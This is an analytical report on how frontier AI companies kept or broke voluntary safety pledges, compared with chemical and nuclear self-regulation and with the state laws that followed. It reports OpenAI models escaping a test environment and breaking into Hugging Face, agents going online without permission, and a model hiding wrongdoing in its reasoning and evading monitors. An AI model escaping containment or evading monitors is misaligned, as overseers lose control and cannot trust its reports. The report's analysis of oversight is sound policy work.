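In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured "to date" on the problem over the next four years. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that share, citing about half a dozen people who knew of its requests. Managers had repeatedly turned the requests down. Both leaders left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that Leike said "safety culture and processes" had given way to products, and that OpenAI disputed this.

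OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded because it was a share of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, not of its later supply. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, it owed 20 units in total, or five a year if it spread them evenly. If its supply grew to 1,000 units a year by 2026, five units would be 0.5% of that year's supply. In later years OpenAI could probably have spared that amount, but in 2023 and 2024 it also needed the same scarce chips for products and new models.

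Sam Altman restated the promise in August 2024 as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company. This could include work well beyond the original problem, such as filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI still has time to claim that it delivered. The team that was supposed to receive the resources no longer exists, and OpenAI has not published accounts that would let anyone check whether it kept the promise.

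### Limits on military use

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed those words. It kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people, and said that some national security work fitted its mission. In December 2024 it agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons company, on defence against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Meta began letting American defence agencies and their contractors use its Llama models in November 2024, although its terms generally banned military uses.

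The companies argued, much as Google did when it dropped its list of forbidden applications, that democratic countries should have the best AI. Critics thought the companies were adjusting their principles to suit a large customer. Both explanations can be true, but a company that had always believed in helping its country's armed forces would not have needed the ban.

Anthropic also relaxed some of its limits, for instance by letting selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. But in early 2026 it refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Voss reports that a federal judge ruled the blacklisting unlawful on 28 August, though a second case was still pending.

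This is the clearest case of a company keeping a limit at a high and immediate cost, and it happened around the same time that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. The kind of promise may explain the difference. Anthropic could refuse a particular use without slowing its research, and it knew roughly which customer it might lose. A pause could have lost it every customer for a period nobody could estimate. Its leaders may also have cared more about surveillance and autonomous weapons, in which case the written limit only recorded a decision they would have made anyway.

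### Safeguards that Anthropic did adopt

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its "ASL-3" protections, the stricter of the two sets it had defined in detail. They include automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons, and tighter security for the model weights. Anthropic was not certain that the model had crossed the threshold for these protections. But its 2024 policy required them unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the threshold, and it could no longer show this for Opus 4.

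Anthropic says it developed the filters to comply with the policy, and its account fits the timing and the detail of the rule. Anthropic later described the cost as reasonable, and the safeguards didn't stop the launch. Other companies added similar filters, so Anthropic might eventually have done so without a policy, but probably later.

Anthropic met its security standard, but eight days before the launch it had amended its policy so that the required security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders.

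In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, although it could have sold the model widely. It wanted them to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools. Version 3.0 of its safety policy had thresholds for weapons, sabotage by AI and automated research, but none for hacking, so the danger of such attacks explains the limited release better than any written promise does.

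A restricted launch also has commercial advantages, because it attracts attention and saves computing power for large customers. But Anthropic's caution had some basis. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, though a less clear practical gain in finding them. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, so the restriction delayed wide sales by about two months.

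### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had warned in its 2025 framework that a model able to hack and to act alone for long periods might get past isolation and monitoring, and so weaken the company's control over every other risk.

Staff also had specific warnings, which OpenAI described in a technical report that August. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity by its agents, but the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents going onto the internet without permission, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. People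 familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the company noticed the intrusion only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

Stopping the test on 27 June might have lost a few days of work on one evaluation, which is little compared with the weeks of disruption that followed in July and August. The amount of work at stake therefore doesn't explain this failure well. Staff had to make a quick judgement, and the company had no rule requiring those who wanted to continue to justify doing so.

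The public pledges were little help. In 2023 OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test models for hacking ability, and the models escaped during such testing. The pledges did not cover how companies should contain these tests. OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run or test in which models used tools.

In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic's models had internet access by mistake. All three companies had published safety frameworks but failed to prevent these break-ins, a risk that most of their outside assessors had not thought to ask about.

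OpenAI has since isolated its tests more strictly and broadened its monitoring. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out a rule that, for serious alerts, the system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff should pause the activity if they cannot confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes. If that rule had applied on 27 June, staff would probably have had to pause the test, because the alarm was real. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, so this is a change in daily practice with a continuing cost.

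### OpenAI's pause

Altman said on 28 July that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Ten days later, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the breach, had reached the Critical level for hacking. The company paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

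Voss attributes the halt of OpenAI's largest training run to Astra's Critical rating. OpenAI confirms the halt but attributes it more broadly to the breach, the early evidence about Astra, and rapid progress in its research. On 18 August the company said that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stresses that other research, training and products continued.

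Whether OpenAI kept its promise to "halt further development" of a Critical model depends on how strictly the promise is read. It applied only until OpenAI had "specified" adequate safeguards, which the company began to do on the day it announced the problem. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until the safeguards were in place, because its framework elsewhere required them to reduce the danger sufficiently during development. On a looser reading, it could continue any work that met the new controls. OpenAI at first said only that it could not rule out the Critical level, then confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

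Several safety experts thought the models that had attacked Hugging Face already appeared to meet the Critical definition, Nolan (2026) reported on 25 July in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project thought so on a plain reading, but noted that the definition requires a model to find flaws "of all severity levels", which left OpenAI room to disagree. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating. A company that rates its own models can also decide when its duty to pause begins.

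OpenAI released Astra on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after its first warning. It said the model was better aligned than its predecessor, citing a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was less likely to reveal wrongdoing in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI had just made monitoring one of its three main safeguards.

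OpenAI's two-week pause in AI training was still a real change in conduct, and the company said it caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as the company's first pause of this kind. Anthropic said the same month that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

The breach, rather than the framework, seems to have started the pause, since Altman spoke of the pause before OpenAI had reached any conclusion about Astra. The framework probably did influence how OpenAI handled Astra. OpenAI used its definitions, cited it as the reason for stricter controls, and would have found it awkward to ignore a document that journalists were already quoting. But in 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and it was still working on the rewrite in mid-August.

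Staff and outsiders were also pressing OpenAI. In late July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to slow AI development. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that even more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that executives at other AI companies publicly demanded details of the breach. Alabama's attorney general did not subpoena OpenAI until late August, after the pause had begun.

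Competition soon had the opposite effect. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by September Altman was discussing a voluntary pause that rival laboratories would join. By then, OpenAI had experienced the disadvantage that Anthropic had cited in February.

### What seems to have decided each case

Companies rarely publish the discussions behind these decisions, so the last column is a judgement about the most likely main cause. Outside pressure includes competition, customer demands and criticism.

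| Case | Cost of keeping the promise | Outcome | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, 2025 | Engineering work and filters | Kept, after an easing of one requirement | The promise |
| Anthropic's limits on Pentagon use, 2026 | Government business | Kept | The promise, or its leaders' convictions |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | About two months of wider sales | Restricted release, which no threshold required | The danger |
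| OpenAI's training pause, 2026 | Weeks of delay to research | Partial pause | The danger, with pressure from staff |
| Controls on Astra, 2026 | Slower work on a finished or nearly finished model | Release after 27 days with more safeguards | The danger and the promise |
| Pause commitments, 2025–26 | Possible loss of the lead | Weaker wording | Outside pressure, from competitors |
| Reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, 2025 | A later launch | Late publication | Outside pressure, from competitors |
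| xAI's honesty limit, 2025 | Holding back a coding model | Release above the limit | Outside pressure, from competitors |
| OpenAI's 20% of computing power, 2023–24 | Fewer chips for products | Reportedly not delivered to the team | Outside pressure, from the market |
| Military limits at OpenAI and Meta, 2024 | Government contracts | Relaxed | Outside pressure, from a customer |

Exact wording alone did not ensure that companies kept their promises. xAI's limit was a single number on a named test, and the company exceeded it within a week. Anthropic's threshold for weapons was much vaguer, but its policy specified what staff should do when they were unsure, and they added the safeguards. OpenAI adopted a similar rule for alerts only after the breach.

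## What does the record of voluntary programmes in other industries show?

Voluntary programmes without inspections or penalties have a poor record. In the 1990s, members of the American chemical industry's programme cut their pollution no faster than other companies, although they may have had fewer accidents. American nuclear operators seem to have done much better, but inspectors visited their plants and a regulator could shut them down. Like nuclear operators, AI developers are few in number, but they compete much harder and have faced far weaker checks.

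### A promise after a disaster

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the industry's American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

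Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 practices. The codes required companies to work on certain areas but did not specify results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it could do so by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A member of the association's board called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

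The Seoul signatories have similar freedom, since they write their own frameworks and run their own tests. American factories have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the government since 1987, so researchers could compare members with non-members before and after the promise, but no such record exists for AI.

### Did members clean up faster?

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) used these reports to study 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Responsible Care included 130 of the companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996, when members owned about a third of the plants.

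The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, based on how large an accidental spill had to be before companies were required to report it. The threshold was one pound for the most dangerous chemicals and 5,000 pounds for a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of the former counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the latter. For each line of business and each year, they then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, and scored each plant on the gap between its actual and expected emissions. A large plant could therefore emit a great deal and still score well if similar plants emitted more.

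Larger and better-known companies were more likely to join, and so were companies whose plants were dirty for their size and type. After joining, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members.

That comparison may be unfair to the programme, because the companies that joined may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. King and Lenox therefore also compared each company with itself over time. This removes any lasting difference between companies, but only those that joined or left during the period provide evidence about the effect of membership. The estimated effect was still negative, but not distinguishable from zero. The researchers concluded that Responsible Care had not sped up its members' progress, but were wary of claiming that the programme had slowed it.

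King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and others to the companies outside it. A member could truthfully have reported large cuts in pollution since signing, although signing had probably not caused them.

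The study has limits. Emissions vary widely from year to year, and its models explained only a small part of the variation. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier.

### Allowing for who joined

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Their main concern was which companies chose to join. As with AI pledges, companies that were already improving may be more likely to join, which would make the programme look more effective than it is. But if companies join because they are struggling to cut pollution and want help, the programme will look less effective than it is.

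They dealt with this by using instrumental variables. The method requires something that makes a company more likely to join but does not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft of the paper, explain it with the example of Dow Chemical:

1. Local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey.
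2. Responsible Care now costs Dow less to join, because it must do some of the work anyway.
3. Dow joins as a company, so its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too.
4. The pressure in New Jersey does nothing directly to the Louisiana plant, so any change there that follows from it should be due to membership.

The researchers also used companies' membership in the trade association before Responsible Care existed, when they would have joined for other reasons, such as lobbying. The New Jersey argument fails if a company that cleans up one plant learns how to clean up its others cheaply. The researchers' statistical tests showed no sign of this, but such tests cannot rule it out.

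In the published paper, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, while pollution across all plants typically fell by 4% a year. The draft, which covered 2,735 plants, had found no clear average effect on air pollution per employee, with estimates ranging from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The size of the harm evidently depends on the sample and the method, so relying on the 15.9% would be rash. But both versions suggest that membership did not produce the large reduction the industry had hoped to show.

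The draft also shows how misleading a simple comparison can be. Membership was associated with about 20% more pollution per employee before the researchers accounted for companies' choice to join. Afterwards the difference was between 3% and 5% and no longer clearly different from zero, so most of the apparent harm came from the kind of company that joined.

### Accidents are a different matter

The same two economists found a much better result for safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69.3% reduction. The estimate fell to 0.66 per 100 plants when they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, but even this smaller figure implies savings of $180 million a year.

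One likely reason is that companies bear much of the cost of their own accidents. An explosion can destroy a plant and bring lawsuits, while the harm from routine emissions falls mostly on the neighbours. A company would want good advice on preventing explosions even if nobody made it follow the advice. If the same is true of AI, pledges should work better against the theft of model weights, which would hurt the developer, than against harms to the public. Developers publish too little about their security for anyone to test this.

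Critics of Responsible Care had complained most about the lack of outside checks. By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 members also had to be certified by an outside body.

In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) followed 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in members' accidents after 2005 with the change at other companies. They found that certification had no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement, and members may already have made the easier improvements. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that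 the auditors in the White House Accord will be enough. An auditor can confirm that a company has a management system without finding out how safely the plant runs.

### Shared reputations, free riders and cover

Companies in the same industry partly share a reputation, because outsiders cannot easily tell the careful ones from the careless. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), cite research which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more market value than the company making the recall. In their own study of the chemical industry, they found that one company's accident did more financial harm to the others after Bhopal, and that this harm decreased after Responsible Care began.

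The programme therefore seems to have protected the industry's reputation while failing to speed up its members' pollution cuts. King and Lenox contrast this with older cases of self-regulation. Fishermen who take too many fish will run out, whatever anyone thinks of them, but an industry trying to protect its reputation can succeed by changing what people believe.

A shared reputation also invites free-riding, which means enjoying a benefit while others pay for it. Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, notes that companies can enjoy many of the benefits of an association's work without joining. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, sorts companies by whether they join and whether they make an effort:

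| | Joins the programme | Stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an effort | Leaders, such as Dow and DuPont | Loners, which have their own reasons to be careful |
| Makes little effort | Laggards, which want the cover | Free riders |

Laggards do the most damage to a programme's credibility. Membership gives a polluter something to show a court or a journalist after an accident, so it is most useful to the companies with the most to hide. Once they join, they may feel less pressure and do less. Leaders may tolerate this because they are so large and so closely tied to the industry that they benefit from its reputation even after making up for the laggards.

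The obvious remedy is to expel laggards. Lenox and Nash studied four trade-association programmes and more than 4,000 American companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. One programme attracted the dirtier companies in its industry, while another attracted the cleaner ones. The programmes that did not attract polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Four programmes are too few to prove that expulsion was the reason, but this is what one would expect if laggards join to avoid scrutiny.

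Industries can impose few stronger penalties. Lobstermen in parts of New England have cut the buoys off the traps of neighbours who overfished, but a trade association cannot sabotage a factory, and competition law limits joint action such as boycotts. A company that dislikes a penalty can also leave the programme.

### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee" because an event at any plant could affect all of them.

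The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams to inspect each US nuclear plant about every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other operators, who can recognise a badly run control room. INPO grades the plant and gives the results to its management. The operators' mutual insurer takes the grades into account when it sets premiums, so a poor grade costs the operator money even if nothing has gone wrong.

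INPO keeps its reports confidential, but it can share them with the government. King and Lenox record that it had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. The commission then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Such referrals were rare, with two in about 20 years, but each operator knew that INPO could make another.

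The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox draw on his work to give three reasons it did better than Responsible Care. INPO had fewer members. Regulation limited competition among them, so a company that closed a reactor for repairs was less likely to lose customers to a rival. The commission also stood behind the institute, as what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

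The evidence for INPO is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care, because every American operator joined and left no group of non-members for comparison. The regulator tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators had seen how much an accident could cost, so safety might have improved a good deal without INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention the same difficulty with self-regulation in other concentrated industries, where nearly all companies tend to join at once.

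### What the threat of regulation does

Governments also run voluntary programmes, typically offering companies publicity or technical help in return for cleaner operations. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash reviewed the US Environmental Protection Agency's programmes. They predicted that few companies would join any but the least consequential ones, because political constraints limit what the agency can offer businesses. An easy programme can grow without achieving much. The record is mixed, though, as some studies of individual programmes have found real cuts in pollution.

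Most leading developers have joined AI pledges, although the pledges offer no direct reward beyond goodwill. By Coglianese and Nash's reasoning, this is a reason to suspect the pledges require little, though companies may also have joined in the hope of heading off regulation.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when companies do what they promise. They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor record of complying with the law were significantly less likely to follow through.

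The finding about threats can be reconciled with the case of INPO if surveillance and threats work differently. A company that promises to improve because an official has just threatened it may do the minimum until the official goes away, whereas one that volunteers and knows that inspectors will keep coming has a reason to continue. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement. Their result on poor compliers also means that voluntary promises do least for the companies that most need to change.

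Andrew King similarly wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. In AI, even the prospect of a law may influence what companies prepare for. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, urges policymakers to use the signal that expected regulation sends. It also found that staff often lacked the training and organisational support to do responsible AI work well, which a public promise does not provide.

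### The Munich accord on elections

The closest digital comparison is the AI Elections Accord, which technology companies announced at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. More than 40 countries were due to vote that year, and the companies wanted to limit fake recordings and images of candidates. Twenty companies signed at first, and the number later grew to 27. Ten of the companies listed in the Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* had also signed the White House commitments.

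*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024) contains eight commitments that ran to the end of 2024. The companies that signed it would develop ways to identify AI-made content, assess their models for the risk of deception, try to detect and deal with deceptive content on their platforms, share what they learned with one another, tell the public what they were doing, work with outside experts, and help to educate voters. The wording is cautious. Companies promised to be "working toward" attaching machine-readable labels "as appropriate" and "seeking to detect" deceptive content. The commitments exclude models meant mainly for research or business customers. The accord has no monitor for the signatories and no penalty for breaking the commitments.

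*Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, examined what followed the accord. Companies had three chances to report. Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to them in May 2024. The accord's website published updates in September, after India, Britain and the European Union had voted. The Brennan Center asked for more information in December.

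About 85% of the companies responded to the senator. Fewer than half sent an update to the website, and 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. On average, the reports covered 66.4% of the commitments. Only six companies did all three: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

The difference in response rates is weak evidence that companies take a promise more seriously when someone with power over them asks about it. But a company that had already replied to Warner may have seen little reason to write again, and by December the elections were over.

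These figures measure what companies reported rather than what they did. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that the researchers accepted the companies' claims as true. They rated a commitment as unmet if a company said nothing about it, and 65.5% of the unmet ratings resulted from companies not submitting reports. Google's voter education work counted as only partly done based on its vague website update, but as done based on its letter to Warner, which mentioned €25 million for media literacy. Wang and colleagues' White House scores have a similar limitation.

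Nobody found direct evidence that AI-made deception changed the result of a major election in 2024. There is little basis for crediting the accord with this, because the Brennan Center had no comparison with companies that did not sign, and the danger may have been smaller than people feared. The assessment does show that, within a year of signing, many companies had failed to keep the accord's easiest promise, which was to tell the public what they were doing.

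### Which of these conditions apply to AI?

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 130 to 160 companies | All US nuclear operators | 20 for Seoul, 6 for the White House Accord |
| Competition among members | Strong | Limited by regulation | Strong |
| Outside inspection | None required | Regular, partly by peers | Recent, at a few companies |
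| Penalties | Expulsion, never used | Higher premiums, referral to the regulator | None in the pledges |
| Public record of results | Yearly emissions from each plant | Regulator's records on each plant | No equivalent |

The small number of frontier developers should help, because each can watch the others. The largest may also be willing to bear some of the cost alone because they have so much at stake in the industry's reputation. The developers share that reputation to a fair degree. After the break-ins of 2026, the White House sought the same promises from six companies, including Nvidia, which is best known for its chips.

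But nuclear operators could share their best methods without helping rivals take their customers. An AI developer that shares how it tests its models may reveal what the models can do, so in this respect AI is more like the chemical industry than nuclear power.

There is little evidence that companies with weak safety practices join AI pledges to shield themselves from scrutiny. The companies that signed first at the White House later scored best, the reverse of what happened in the chemical industry. But the six Seoul signatories that never published a safety framework remain on the list, so any company that joined for protection from scrutiny still has it.

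The speed of AI development makes the nuclear model hard to copy directly. Reactors run for decades, so inspectors who return after two years find much the same machine, while an AI developer may replace its best model several times in that period. King and Lenox could follow the same 246 chemicals for a decade, but a test of an AI model's dangerous abilities may be out of date before its results are in, as Anthropic found with its laboratory trials on biological weapons.

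Both older programmes also began after a disaster. The accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor but killed no one at the time, so operators received a severe warning with harm they could bear. The break-in at Hugging Face may have done something similar for AI, since new promises and stricter controls followed within months. Bhopal was far worse, but the programme it prompted had no inspectors for more than a decade. Industries that have many small accidents can also learn from them, and insurers can price the risk. If the gravest harm from AI comes without smaller accidents before it, developers will have no accident record to learn from, and a programme that improves only after its first disaster will be too late to prevent that harm.

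## Do voluntary pledges lead to binding law or take its place?

Pledges have both led to binding law and taken its place. Writing a safety framework began as company policy and is now a legal duty in the European Union and California. It will become one in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. The US Congress has passed no comparable law, and the Speaker of the House pointed to the White House accord when he argued for waiting. But Senate talks had stalled before the companies signed, so the accord was probably more an excuse for inaction than the cause of it.

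### Stepping stone or substitute

People who see pledges as a step towards binding law argue that nobody knew in 2023 what a good rule for frontier AI would look like. In their view, companies try out methods, officials learn which ones are workable, and legislators then make those compulsory for all companies, including those that never signed a pledge. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, described something like this on the day of the accord, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He wanted to convene the industry, find out what "self-imposed regs" it could operate within, and perhaps arrive at a form of certification. The companies and the president also allowed for this possibility in the accord, writing that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps".

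Other people see pledges as a substitute for law. Politicians act when the public is worried, and a signing ceremony relieves the worry while burdening companies far less than a statute would. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, asked his colleagues whether they trusted companies heading for the largest stock-market flotations in history to regulate themselves when they could maximise profit. Some people would welcome the substitution. Londono, for instance, values the accord because it points towards a standard for self-regulation.

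A company can gain from a pledge even if it expects to change nothing. Suppose a law would cost Tarn, the hypothetical company from earlier, $50 million a year and has a 60% chance of passing. Tarn's expected cost is $30 million a year. If a pledge costs $5 million a year to keep and lowers the law's chance of passing to 40%, the expected cost falls to $25 million ($5 million plus 40% of $50 million). On these figures, Tarn should sign whether or not the pledge makes anyone safer.

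### How one promise became law

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and 16 companies promised at Seoul in May 2024 to publish their own. Legislators and regulators then took up the idea:

| Law | What became compulsory | From |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through its Code of Practice | Assessing and reducing severe risks; signatories of the Code do this through a framework that they give to the regulator | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
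| California's SB 53 | Publishing a framework and complying with it | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publishing a framework, and reporting critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | January 2027; audits from 2028 |

The European arrangement is the least direct. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but says little about how. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the voluntary Code sets out the method. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has the same obligations but must find another way to show that it meets them.

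The Code is stricter about thresholds than the Seoul text. The Seoul signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold. Under the Code, as METR quotes it, a company must define risk tiers that "are measurable", including at least one that its model has not yet reached, so it cannot list only dangers its model already poses and have nothing left to trigger a response. The Code's signatories also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, which is the closest any of these laws comes to the pause promised at Seoul. Most of this happens out of public view, because the Code requires companies to publish only a summary of their frameworks, and only where that is needed to address the risks.

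California did the reverse with SB 53, which makes the framework public but leaves its content largely to the company. The law applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must describe how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the thresholds can be as high or as vague as the developer likes. In the bill's findings, legislators noted that major developers had already voluntarily made frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them were reporting enough to protect the public. This is the best evidence that a voluntary practice shaped a binding law.

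The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature approved in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it close to California's much weaker law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, compares the California, New York and Illinois laws and groups them around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois goes further than the other two by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls the Illinois law, SB 315, the first state law to do so.

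The maximum penalties differ widely. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

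### Fines for breaking one's own rules

Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The requirement to "comply with" the framework makes the developer's own promises legally binding. If the developer breaks them, the attorney general can sue, and a court sets the penalty based on how serious the violation was. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

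Suppose a developer, Tarn, writes in its framework that it will test every new frontier model for three weeks before release. If it then launches one after five days, it has broken its own rule, and California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Had Tarn written that it "may conduct such testing as it considers appropriate", launching after five days would probably not have broken the rule. Tarn's lawyers will prefer the second wording because the companies that make the most precise promises run the greatest legal risk.

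The law partly limits this temptation. A framework must cover the subjects listed in the law, so a company cannot drop thresholds altogether. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that had promised three weeks of testing would therefore have to disclose and explain any material weakening of that promise. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, which makes it risky for a company to keep a promise on its website while ignoring it.

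A company can also keep its voluntary commitments and its legal compliance in separate documents. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for California and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. It could then experiment with ambitious commitments in the voluntary policy while staying careful in the compliance framework. But the promises outsiders quote most often may not be the ones a court would enforce.

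Fear of fines under SB 53 may have made companies' promises vaguer, but Anthropic's main rivals already had vague frameworks and had loosened their promises in early 2025, before California had passed anything. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The timing suggests a link, but Anthropic made the change in its voluntary document and gave other reasons. The maximum fine of $1 million also seems too small to make a company drop a promise it values, and for the same reason it won't make a company keep a promise that would cost it months of sales.

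The first disputes show that a law adds a means of enforcement. The Midas Project, the nonprofit that graded the Seoul signatories, argued in September 2026 that OpenAI might have violated SB 53 with its latest releases. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. In California, an official can investigate such a complaint and take the company to court, whereas the British parliamentarians who in 2025 accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises could only write an open letter.

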